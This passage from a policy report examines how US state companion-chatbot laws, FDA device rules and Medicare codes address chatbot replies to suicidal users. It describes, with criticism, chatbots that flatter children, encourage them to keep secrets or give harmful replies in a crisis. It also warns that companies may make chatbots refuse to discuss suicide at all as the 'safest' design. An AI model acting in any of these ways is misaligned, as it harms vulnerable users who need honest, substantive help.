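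Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado and Georgia also require escalation procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. They name Hawaii's law as the only one besides Oregon's that refers even indirectly to clinical practice, because it mentions "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. California's SB 243 contains the same phrase, so it should be included too.

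Washington's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like Oregon's, lets injured people sue. BakerHostetler's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) calls the law's protections the strongest of the four states that had acted by then, but it was published before California passed SB 1119. Connecticut bars companies from offering children a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. A protocol alone does not satisfy this rule, which depends on what the chatbot is capable of doing.

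New York moved in the same direction in October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law, which bans companion chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe" features with children, including flattery and encouragement of secrecy. It takes effect in January 2027. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that tracks this legislation, told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). The ban on encouraging secrecy could matter a great deal in a crisis, because a chatbot that agrees to keep a child's suicidal thoughts private may keep a parent from finding out.

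The table sets out the laws with the most detailed crisis duties.

| Law | Trigger | Required response | Evidence standard | Reporting | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York (2025) | User expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm | Referral to a crisis service | "Reasonable efforts" | None | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | User expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | Referral; protocol against harmful content | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring ideation | Protocol online; yearly state report from July 2027 | Private suits; actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
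| California SB 1119 (children) | Risk of harmful content; credible and imminent threat | Referral; then parental notice or direct link to 988 | Risk assessment and independent audit | Safety policy and audit summary online | $5,000 or $15,000 per child; private suits for actual harm |
| Oregon | Suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent | Link to 988; further intervention if ideation continues | Evidence-based detection; clinical best practices | Yearly, on the operator's website | Private suits for loss or injury |
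| Colorado | Prompts about suicidal ideation or self-harm | Protocol, with escalation for repeated or severe signs | No clinical standard | Yearly, to the attorney general | Attorney general, under consumer protection law |

Technology firms have sought wording in these laws that would exempt some of their key products, according to *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026). While bills in six states were still pending, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* warned that all but Georgia's contained an exception for web applications that could exempt popular chatbots from companies like Meta and Google. The most restrictive of those bills also left enforcement to attorneys general alone, which would protect companies from lawsuits by families.

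### Whether ChatGPT is a companion

All these duties apply only if the chatbot meets a statutory definition. The hardest chatbot to classify is a general-purpose one that remembers earlier conversations and has a warm manner.

The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the interaction, asking emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to the user, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. The statute joins these three criteria with "and", so a system that lacks any one of them is not a companion.

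A chatbot with memory has the first feature, and many users discuss the personal matters that the third requires. It is doubtful whether general-purpose chatbots have the second. Asking "Are you safe right now?" after a suicidal message responds directly to the user, but opening the next day's conversation with "How are you feeling after last night?" probably does not. A company could avoid the law by training its model never to ask follow-up questions like that, even though many people would consider it kinder and safer to ask. The company could also argue that it designed an assistant and not a relationship, or that its chatbot falls under the exception for systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance. New York's law therefore probably does not cover most general-purpose chatbots, although a sufficiently warm one would be a reasonable test case.

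California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities. It covers an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across interactions. Pew's finding that 4% of US adults use chatbots for companionship is good evidence that chatbots have that capability, whatever their makers intended. The exception for productivity tools and customer service applies only to bots used *only* for those purposes, which excludes ChatGPT. While SB 243 was still a bill, Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that it could cover business chatbots that people can also use as companions. A general-purpose chatbot with memory is very likely a companion chatbot in California, and switching the memory off would give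 its maker a better argument that it is not.

Colorado's law covers any AI system that is open to the general public and "primarily simulates human conversation", according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). This definition has little to do with whether the system forms relationships with users. Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use similarly broad language. ChatGPT easily fits Colorado's definition unless an exception for business or narrow uses applies.

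The chatbot that plays a psychologist is a companion under all of these definitions. In California, the operator must supply the crisis protocol, and the operator is whoever makes the platform available to users. The person who wrote the character would not have to supply it, nor would a company that only trained the underlying model.

The wellness app may come closer to New York's definition than ChatGPT does, because a daily "How are you feeling?" is the kind of unprompted emotional question the law describes. If the app also remembers the answers and presents itself as a friendly character, it probably qualifies. California's law would probably cover it too, but not an app that only records moods and plays meditations, because that app would not meet a user's social needs as the statute uses the term. The app's maker is the operator, so it must supply a crisis protocol even if the company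 that provides its model already has one.

Colorado's law doesn't cover a prescribed device because the general public can't use it without a clinician's order. California's SB 243 has no exception for medical devices, so a device that responds to free text like a person and builds a relationship over weeks of treatment could still count as a companion chatbot. SB 1119 exempts FDA-regulated devices only from its rule against diagnosing or treating a child.

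### The cheapest way to comply

The adult's message at one in the morning expresses suicidal ideation plainly enough for a simple list of phrases to detect it. The operator of a companion chatbot could respond with a fixed banner that refers the user to 988. In California, the operator would also need a filter for harmful output, a web page describing its protocol and a counter for its annual report. A company could build most of this in days without retraining its model.

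The banner would satisfy the referral duty in both New York and California, but possibly not the rest of either statute. New York requires reasonable efforts to detect and "address" suicidal ideation, and lists the referral as a minimum. If the banner appeared above a reply that encouraged the user to die, the attorney general could argue that the company had not addressed the user's suicidal ideation. California's requirement for a protocol against harmful content would support a similar claim. The company would answer that both laws require a protocol but don't require it to work every time.

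Neither law clearly forbids a poor reply. The model could misinterpret the adult's message, give general advice or end the conversation, and the company would still have made its referral. New York's law and SB 243 also don't specify how the reply should change after two months of nightly conversations.

The referral duty in SB 243 begins when a user "expresses" suicidal thoughts, which may not cover indirect hints, such as a question about the height of a local bridge from someone who has just lost a job. The requirement for evidence-based methods might push a company to look for such hints, but the statute does not define what counts as evidence. A company could cite studies of the standard questions clinicians usually ask to measure suicidal ideation, or studies of classifiers that infer it from whatever people type.

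Oregon's law comes closest to requiring a good response. If the adult replies to the banner with "I've called them before and it didn't help", the company could not just show the same banner again. It would need clinical grounds for what it does next. But the clinicians OpenAI asked to judge replies often disagreed, so a company could probably find experts to support either a longer conversation or a firm second referral. A court could more easily identify a company that had consulted no clinicians than one that had followed poor advice.

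SB 1119 requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from encouraging self-harm or discouraging a child from telling an adult about a safety concern, and to show an auditor how they tested those measures. This could affect training as well as the banner, because a fixed message doesn't stop the model from giving harmful advice in the next sentence. The protection ends at 18, so the adult in the test is covered only if the operator chooses to apply the children's rules to everyone.

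These laws mostly punish missed crises. Neither New York's law nor SB 243 penalizes referring people who are not in danger, so a cautious company has a reason to lower its classifier's threshold and accept more unnecessary referrals. The harm would go beyond a few unneeded banners if the company decided that refusing to discuss suicide was the safest way to show that its chatbot never produces suicidal content.

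### What the reports will reveal

None of the yearly reports in the table is due yet. California's first reports will cover referrals made during 2026, so operators should already be counting them. Oregon's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires publication by 31 December each year, according to the Oregon Legislature's *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary*. SB 1119's audits come later still. For now, outsiders can read the protocols companies publish under SB 243, but they have no official data on whether those protocols work.

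The number of referrals will not be very informative on its own. A company that loosens its classifier's threshold will report more referrals, including both more false alarms and more people in danger. Without a separate estimate of how many users were suicidal, a reader could not tell whether a company with few referrals had a safe product or a bad detector.

Oregon's reports should reveal more because, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, operators must explain how clinical best practices inform their response to users who remain suicidal after a referral. Researchers can compare that explanation with the chatbot's behaviour. A state could make the numbers more useful by requiring operators to report false alarm rates and results from a shared set of test conversations, including long ones.

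The number of companies that should report is uncertain. A fiscal analysis of an earlier version of California's *SB 1119* could not give an objective count of operators in the state. It cited one estimate of more than 100 companion apps in use worldwide, but that figure would not include general-purpose chatbots that happen to meet the definition.

Colorado's draft rules require operators to submit their suicide and self-harm protocols with the annual report, which may give the attorney general more information about them (Colorado Department of Law, 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*). The department has also said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that this promise does not bind later decisions and asked for at least twelve months to comply (Crenshaw, 2026,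 *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Parent advocates, by contrast, consider the law's demand for "reasonable measures" weak and want the legislature to strengthen it (Wilson, 2026, *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*).

Both complaints have some merit. Under that policy, a company that honestly adopts a poor protocol has little to fear at first, because it has not committed an egregious and intentional violation. The business lobby is also right that a statement of priorities offers little security, especially because Attorney General Phil Weiser ran for governor in November and a successor may take a different view.

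### Human takeover in China

None of the American laws in the table requires a person to join the conversation. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, proposed this requirement in December 2025 in draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. If a user explicitly threatened suicide or self-harm, a human would have to take over the conversation and the provider would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers would collect these contact details from children and older people at registration. The regulator may have changed these terms in the final rules.

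The draft would change the outcome for the adult at one in the morning far more than a hotline banner would, but it would be expensive for a large service. If each of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users who show suicidal intent in a week needed half an hour with a person, the company would need about 15,000 full-time staff, not counting false alarms. Because the draft's requirement is triggered only by an explicit threat, it would take fewer staff but miss people who only hint at their plans.

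Requiring providers to contact a guardian also carries a risk that showing a banner does not, because the guardian may be the person the user fears. SB 1119 makes an exception when notice would endanger the child, and OpenAI's feature for adults relies on a contact the user has chosen. The Chinese proposal gives more priority to involving a human quickly, which is most defensible when the danger is immediate and the provider has someone competent to send.

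### The federal challenge to state laws

President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. It directed the Department of Justice to form a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funding from states with onerous rules, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The order does not have the force of an act of Congress, so it does not excuse operators from New York's or California's requirements. Ten states still passed AI companion laws in the following year.

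The order called for a proposed federal law that would override conflicting state rules but leave state child-safety protections alone. That exception fits SB 1119 well. New York's 2025 law and SB 243 are more exposed because their crisis duties also protect adults. The order's instruction to the litigation task force contains no such exception.

A lawsuit against the companion laws would probably argue that they burden interstate commerce or violate the First Amendment. The commerce argument is fairly weak. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise most of them. A company could make a better argument about compelled speech, because in *NIFLA v. Becerra* the Court blocked a California law that made pregnancy centres post notices about services they did not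 provide. A hotline referral also concerns someone else's service, but it is short, factual and much less controversial than that notice, which mentioned abortion. The bans on flattery and other conversational habits look more vulnerable than the referral duty, because they restrict what the chatbot may say and define the forbidden speech loosely.

Congress could override the state laws, which is called preemption. By August 2026, the House had passed the KIDS Act, and Senate committees had approved the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act (Gluck and Fryc, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026). The KIDS Act would require chatbots to remind all users every three hours that they are not human. A fourth bill, the GUARD Act, would prohibit companies from providing companion chatbots to minors, according to ABA Journal's *State Regulation*. None of the four bills had become law by August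 2026.

The preemption clause in such a bill could matter more to a suicidal user than its crisis provisions. If the federal referral duty were a minimum, it would extend the hotline message to the 38 states without a companion law, and Oregon could still require clinical follow-up. If it replaced state law, more users would see a hotline number, but companies would lose their strongest legal reasons to improve what the chatbot writes after it.

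## When a chatbot is a medical device

Several state laws make an exception for software that the FDA has cleared. The FDA can also regulate a chatbot directly. It can make a company show that a product is safe and effective before anyone uses it, which no companion law lets a state do, but only if the product is a medical device. Whether a chatbot is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker says it is for, and much less on what it writes to a suicidal user.

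### Intended use

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device to include an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in their cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention. Software can meet this definition. For this purpose, major depression counts as a disease but everyday stress does not.

A product's intended use is what its maker says or shows the product is for. The regulation defines this as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. Evidence of this intent can include the company's statements, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution, according to FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). An app marketed as a treatment for depression would therefore be a device, while one marketed as a way to unwind probably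 would not, even if both ran on the same model and gave identical replies.

Congress has excluded some software from the definition of a medical device. Other software meets the definition but poses so little risk that the FDA uses enforcement discretion, meaning that it chooses not to apply requirements it legally could. The FDA generally has to review riskier devices before they are sold, through one of three routes.

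| Status | Which products | What the FDA reviews before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Not a device | Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any disease | Nothing |
| Enforcement discretion | Low-risk devices, such as an app that offers psychiatric patients a "skill of the day" for anxiety | Nothing, as long as the policy lasts |
| 510(k) clearance | Low- to moderate-risk devices that resemble one already on the market | Whether the device is as safe and effective as the existing one |
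| De Novo authorisation | New kinds of low- to moderate-risk device | Safety and effectiveness, usually with special rules for that kind of device |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Independent proof of safety and effectiveness |

Device makers must also report certain injuries and malfunctions to the FDA after a device is sold, but device law does not require a company to report a dangerous answer from its general-purpose chatbot.

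In January 2026 the FDA revised two guidance documents that affect which products count as medical devices. One covers general wellness products, which make only wellness claims and pose little risk. Under this policy, an app can claim to help with stress or sleep, but not to treat an anxiety disorder. The revision mainly loosened the policy for wearables that estimate measurements such as blood pressure, so it changed little for chatbots.

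The other document concerns clinical decision support, software that advises health professionals. Such software can fall outside the device definition if the professional can check the basis for its advice, so a program that suggests treatment options to a therapist might qualify. The FDA relaxed its approach here too, but the exclusion still doesn't cover advice to patients, so a chatbot that talks to them can't qualify.

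A wellness chatbot will struggle most with the requirement that it pose little risk. A meditation recording is much the same for every listener, but a chatbot that composes its own replies may have to answer someone in crisis. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records two views from the committee's November meeting. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research argued that wellness tools and mental health devices overlap, because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Derrick Hull of Slingshot AI argued that products like its chatbot, Ash, can remain low risk under the existing rules. Zuckerman's argument is stronger on the facts, since a company can't choose what its users will type, but the FDA has not adopted it as policy.

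### The four products under device law

The general-purpose chatbot is probably not a medical device, because its maker doesn't offer it as treatment. If so, device law doesn't regulate how it answers the adult who messages it at one in the morning.

The companion chatbot's status depends on who is responsible for its claim to be a psychologist. If the company wrote the character and advertised it as help for depression, it has offered a treatment for a disease, and the character is an unauthorised medical device. If a user wrote the character, the company can argue that the claim isn't its own. That argument would be weaker if the platform recommended the character to people who searched for "depression", because how a product is distributed counts as evidence of intent. As with the therapy bans, the company could remove most of the risk by changing the character's description.

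A wellness app stays outside FDA review as long as it keeps to stress and mood, but some useful crisis features could bring it closer to being regulated as a medical device. The FDA treats software that contributes to the assessment, evaluation or monitoring of a psychiatric patient as a diagnostic device. Showing everyone a hotline number is very unlikely to fit that description, but scoring each user's suicide risk and tracking the score over several weeks might.

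The prescribed version in the test is clearly a medical device, but it doesn't exist yet. By November 2025 the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital devices for mental health, and none of them used AI. Moen (2026) checked the FDA's list of 1,614 AI-enabled devices on 29 September 2026 for *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a status page run by an app company, and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition. In the same month the Department of Health and Human Services told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised a generative AI device for any purpose.

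### When the maker knows how people use it

OpenAI knows that many people discuss their mental health with ChatGPT, and it has published an estimate of how many show signs of suicidal intent. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, told the FDA that 24% of a representative sample of 2,000 US adults had used language models for mental health. The research group Data & Society argued in its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* that language models regularly function as mental health tools, and that this complicates the usual idea of intended use.

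The regulation gives this argument some support. If a maker knows that people use its product for an unadvertised purpose, the FDA may treat that knowledge as evidence of intent. The regulation also says that a company does not intend a new use merely because it knows health professionals are using its product that way. But this protection applies to devices already lawfully on the market, so it doesn't clearly help the maker of a chatbot that has never been a device.

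Case law is less favourable to the argument. In *Action on Smoking and Health v. Harris* (1980), on whether smokers' reasons for smoking could make cigarettes a drug, a federal appeals court accepted that consumers' use of a product might establish intent, but only if they used it almost exclusively for the medical purpose. ChatGPT is far from that threshold, because most people use it for other things. A specialist quoted in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses New Regulatory Questions for FDA, Medical Industry* could not see the FDA ever regulating ChatGPT itself, because medicine is not its intended use.

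A company's knowledge of how people use its general-purpose chatbot is therefore unlikely to make the chatbot a device, but that knowledge combined with a design choice might. If OpenAI launched a "depression coach" mode, the FDA could treat that mode as a device without treating the rest of ChatGPT as one, because its software policy applies to individual functions as well as whole products.

Like the Illinois therapy ban, device law may discourage companies from offering more than a hotline number. For the November 2025 meeting, the FDA defined digital mental health devices to include products for psychiatric conditions that "increase a patient's access to mental health professionals". A broad reading of that definition could cover a feature that connects a suicidal user to a counsellor. The FDA is unlikely to pursue a company for offering such a feature, and it could remove the doubt by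 stating that a chatbot isn't a device merely because it detects a crisis and refers the user to help.

### How cleared devices deal with a crisis

Rejoyn, from Otsuka and Click Therapeutics, received 510(k) clearance in 2024. Clinicians prescribe it to adults with major depression who are taking an antidepressant. Patients spend six weeks doing memory exercises with pictures of emotional faces and taking short lessons based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful ways of thinking and behaving.

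Rejoyn's makers mostly left suicide risk to be handled outside the app. Their trial excluded people at significant risk of suicide. According to the safety information, the app cannot alert the patient's clinician, and patients with thoughts of self-harm should contact a health professional, call 911 or go to an emergency room. The adult in the test would have nowhere to type the message, so Rejoyn could not give a harmful reply, but it also would not detect the crisis.

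Motivista (CT-155) is a similar case. The FDA cleared it on 30 July 2026 for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation. Moen describes it as a narrow prescription treatment, not conversational AI. Like most authorised mental health devices, it relies on a prescriber to supervise the patient's care. The FDA describes computerised behavioural therapy devices as supplementing usual care under such supervision.

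This approach is reasonable for a set of exercises. The FDA reviews whether the product helps its intended patients, and the clinician remains responsible for emergencies. But the approach gives little guidance on how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal patient, because the cleared products avoid open conversation. A patient could become suicidal after being prescribed a device with a free-text box, even if its maker excluded suicidal people from the trial.

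FDA clearance also does not guarantee strong evidence of benefit. Rejoyn's trial of 386 people narrowly missed statistical significance on its main measure of depression. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen told the advisory committee that the FDA had previously cleared digital devices on limited evidence, and he called for rigorous trials of any AI therapy tool.

### Therabot and the people behind it

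The best-known trial of a generative AI therapist tested Therabot, which Nicholas Jacobson's team built at Dartmouth College. The team first trained models on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, but those models gave unsafe or ineffective replies. It then had experts write example conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy, and trained Therabot on those.

The trial, published in *NEJM AI* in March 2025, enrolled 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptom scores fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. The difference was large, but part of it may have come from the attention and hope that any new treatment brings, which a waiting list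 doesn't control for.

The Therabot trial excluded actively suicidal people, but some participants expressed suicidal thoughts anyway. The chatbot's classifier checked for signs of a crisis and offered ways to get help. Staff also read every message in near real time and assessed risk when needed. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice.

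The results therefore describe a chatbot monitored by staff, and the trial's safety record may not carry over to a product without that monitoring. At the same rate, 100,000 users would require about 14,000 safety interventions, and staff would have to read all 100,000 users' messages to find them. A company could instead have staff read only the conversations that the classifier selects, but the trial did not test this.

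Jacobson doesn't expect regulators to provide this supervision. He told the advisory committee that developers must test their models continuously themselves because the models change so quickly, while the FDA audits how they do it. He also opposed rules limiting such products to one diagnosis or requiring a prescription, because patients often have several conditions and millions of people already use unregulated chatbots.

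### The advisory committee's imaginary chatbot

The transcript of the advisory committee's meeting on 6 November 2025, FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), records the opening remarks of its chair, Ami Bhatt. She said the meeting was "not focused on broadly available generative AI platforms", which are the products most people use. The panel instead discussed products for diagnosing or treating mental health conditions. No such product that used generative AI was on the market with FDA authorisation.

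The FDA asked the panel to imagine a prescription chatbot, built on a large language model, that adults with major depression who are not in therapy would use alone at home. It then asked about other versions. One would be sold without a prescription to people who already had a diagnosis, another would diagnose depression on its own, and a third would treat several conditions related to sadness. Finally, the agency asked about extending the product to children. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, these scenarios greatly concerned the panel and at times left it speechless.

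Much of the panel's advice on crises was about preparing for them. The panel said a clinician should evaluate the patient before prescribing the chatbot, and the two should agree on a plan in case symptoms get worse. Developers could add a "single tap" button to reach further help, including emergency services, and the label should contain crisis information (FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025)). The prescriber should also be able to see how the patient is using the product.

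For the adult in the test, the plan might be the most valuable of these. It could name a sister to call or a clinic that is open at night, details the maker of a general-purpose chatbot can't easily know. The button is less reliable because the user has to press it. Automatic alerts don't depend on the user, but Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association warned that clinicians often ignore alerts that arrive too frequently.

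The panel also wanted testing to start under clinicians' supervision and human involvement to decrease only as evidence accumulated. One member, Omer Liran, asked how to stop companies from meeting a human oversight rule with too few staff. Chase Chick, whose company has licensed counsellors intervene in its app, replied that regulators should require enough licensed professionals for the number of users and hold them accountable.

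Members asked for trials with stronger comparison groups than a waiting list, fewer exclusions and more outcomes, including how often the chatbot misses a safety problem. A trial that excludes suicidal patients can't measure how well a chatbot treats them, so fewer exclusions could show considerably more about how chatbots behave in a crisis. But a trial that includes them would need close supervision, which again makes the chatbot look safer than it would be alone.

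The panel wanted companies to monitor released products for declining performance, overuse and uses beyond the original purpose, and to give patients and clinicians a clear way to report harm. Neither of the FDA's summaries lists false alarms among the things to measure, and the state reporting rules also omit them.

The panel was much more wary of versions available without a prescription. It would consider one only for mild depression in people with a confirmed diagnosis, and thought AI could not yet reliably detect suicidal risk or rule out other illnesses on its own. For children, members wanted large paediatric trials and continuous oversight by clinicians. Yet undiagnosed adults and teenagers already discuss their depression with general-purpose chatbots, without a prescription or a clinician. This is close to the use the panel found most dangerous, but the panel's safeguards don't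 cover it because the makers don't claim to provide treatment.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices. The paper is neither final nor draft guidance. The agency's page about it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas.

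The paper proposes ranking each function of a device on two scales. One runs from giving information to taking action without human involvement, and the other is how serious the consequences would be if the user relied on an incorrect output. A chatbot that treats depression would rank high on the second scale if it could miss a suicidal patient. On the first scale, showing a hotline number counts as giving information, while automatically alerting a clinician counts as taking action. If the FDA demands more evidence for actions, a company may choose to show the hotline number because that is easier to get authorised, even where an alert would protect the patient better.

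Reviewers can't test every possible conversation. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the paper as saying that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual methods. The FDA is therefore considering assessing devices' competence in a way loosely modelled on how doctors qualify, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical settings. It might compare a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026).

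Either comparison would be difficult in a crisis. OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about which replies were desirable, so a panel's consensus would settle the easy cases but not many of the ambiguous ones. A median clinician is a more practical standard, but clinicians are normally unavailable at the hour when the adult sends the message. This patient's realistic alternative to the device may be ChatGPT or no help.

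Another question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Statistics provide a good reason to consider this. If none of the 300 patients in a trial attempts suicide, the true rate could still be about 1%, since the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is roughly three divided by the number of patients. At that rate, 1,000 of 100,000 users would attempt suicide. Only large-scale monitoring can rule out a risk of that size, but it requires exposing many patients to the product first.

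Many device makers will build on a model that another company can change without warning, and an update could alter how the product responds to suicidal thoughts. The FDA would hold the device maker responsible for the finished product. Model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models, which device makers could cite in their applications. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA also asked how contracts and technical controls could help device makers detect and respond to such updates.

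The device's own maker may also want to change it, but can't always do so as quickly as OpenAI changes ChatGPT, because a significant change to an authorised device may need another review. The FDA already lets companies agree on some changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". A plan that covered crisis messages and classifier thresholds would let a maker fix a dangerous response quickly, without another full review.

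The most important question for existing chatbots is which generative AI functions are devices and which the FDA would leave alone. The paper doesn't explain this, according to Covington, a law firm that advises device companies. The agency received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Commenters included patients, health care providers and device companies (Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

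The US Chamber of Commerce supported the two scales but wanted the FDA to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a medical device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of companions and chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health. The Chamber's position follows the statute more closely. Gil Abinader's better reflects which chatbots suicidal people use, but to act on it the FDA would have to interpret "intended use" more broadly or would need a new law.

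AGG's *Paranoid Android* reports that comments on the earlier committee meeting focused heavily on identifying and responding to crises. Formal policy may still take years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI in devices in 2019, and the main guidance documents came years later. But the agency has listed guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices as in development.

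### Woebot's exit and the TEMPO pilot

Woebot, one of the first therapy chatbots, closed its app on 30 June 2025 after about 1.5 million people had used it. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news outlet STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. She also said AI was moving faster than the regulator. Woebot wanted to use large language models, but the FDA had not worked out how to review them.

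Darcy's account is plausible, but the FDA did not order the app to close. Woebot had operated for years without authorisation and could have continued to sell support for stress and mood. It needed FDA authorisation only to market the chatbot as a treatment. The outcome was still perverse for crisis safety. Woebot could misunderstand a suicidal user, but it could not improvise a harmful answer because people had written its replies in advance. The general-purpose chatbots that remained could misunderstand a suicidal user and also improvise a harmful answer.

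The FDA has since opened a cheaper way to offer treatment. In December 2025 it announced the TEMPO pilot (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) alongside a Medicare payment model called ACCESS. The pilot lets selected companies provide certain devices without premarket authorisation while they collect data on how patients do. One participant, Limbic, delivers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, according to MedTech Dive. The voice agent is the closest real product to the prescribed device in the test, because patients can describe a crisis to it in their own words.

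TEMPO could have given Woebot the opportunity Darcy wanted. It could also provide better evidence about crises than a short trial that excludes suicidal patients, depending on which data the FDA requires. Average depression scores could improve even if the voice agent missed several suicidal callers, so participating companies would also need to record missed crises, false alarms and how long a person took to respond.

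## What insurers and Medicare pay for

FDA authorisation lets a company sell software as a treatment, but it doesn't oblige anyone to pay for it. Insurers decide separately whether to pay, and they can set conditions. For example, an insurer could refuse to pay for a chatbot that lacks a tested crisis protocol, without having to prove in court that the chatbot had harmed someone. This only influences developers that want insurers' money. OpenAI can ignore such conditions because it sells ChatGPT directly to consumers and businesses.

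### Medicare's three codes

Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. In January 2025 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, began paying for digital mental health treatment under three billing codes. Noridian's *Understanding Digital Mental Health Treatments* (2025), a guide from one of the contractors that process Medicare claims, describes them. G0552 pays for supplying a device and teaching the patient to use it. G0553 pays for the first 20 minutes a month that a clinician spends managing the treatment, and G0554 pays for each additional 20 minutes.

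Medicare pays for the prescribed device in the test only if the FDA has cleared it as a computerised behavioural therapy device, a class of prescription-only products that deliver therapy for a particular condition alongside outpatient care. A clinician authorised to diagnose and treat mental disorders must then order it. The patient must already be in treatment under a written plan, which the device supplements.

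The clinician must also buy the device and supply it "incident to" their professional services, as part of care that they provide and bill for. Medicare therefore pays the clinician, who pays the developer. It pays nothing if the patient supplies the device, so nobody can bill Medicare for a patient's app subscription. Finally, the clinician must use the device for the purpose in its FDA classification.

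In 2026 CMS extended the codes to devices for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), on the same terms, according to CMS's *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary* (2025). The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that CMS was also reviewing comments on whether to pay separately for other digital tools that clinicians use in a mental health treatment plan. That would be a larger change, because the tools could include software that the FDA has never reviewed, depending on how CMS defined them.

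None of these conditions specifies what a device must do when a patient is suicidal. Requiring a treatment plan and a prescribing clinician helps indirectly, because someone who knows the patient can ask about suicidal thoughts and agree with them on what to do in an emergency. G0553 also requires at least one conversation with the patient or a caregiver during the month. But the clinician can have that conversation and still not learn about a message the patient sent the device at night, because no code requires the device to pass it on.

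CMS also decided against reducing the payment when a patient abandons the treatment, because people in mental health care often stop and start. That is sensible, since a reduction would give developers a reason to keep patients in an app that wasn't helping them. But it also means the developer receives the same payment if a patient quits after the device has handled a crisis badly.

CMS could write a more useful condition for G0552 by requiring a named member of staff to receive crisis alerts and respond within a set time. In July 2026, CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) proposed a similar condition for remote patient monitoring, which Medicare would pay for only when a practice's own clinical staff, not contractors, do the work.

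### Rates and use

G0552 has no national price. When CMS created the code, it had received only four invoices from interested parties, and they varied so widely that it left the price to its regional contractors, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS puts forward meager offering for digital health* (2024). A developer planning a trial can't be sure what a successful product would earn.

Fierce Healthcare put the 2025 payment for each 20 minutes of management at roughly $21.67. That equals the 0.67 units Medicare assigned to the service times the dollar value of one unit that year. The figure may therefore cover only the clinician's work, in which case the full fee, including the practice's costs, is higher. Either way, the money pays for the clinician's time and doesn't go to the developer.

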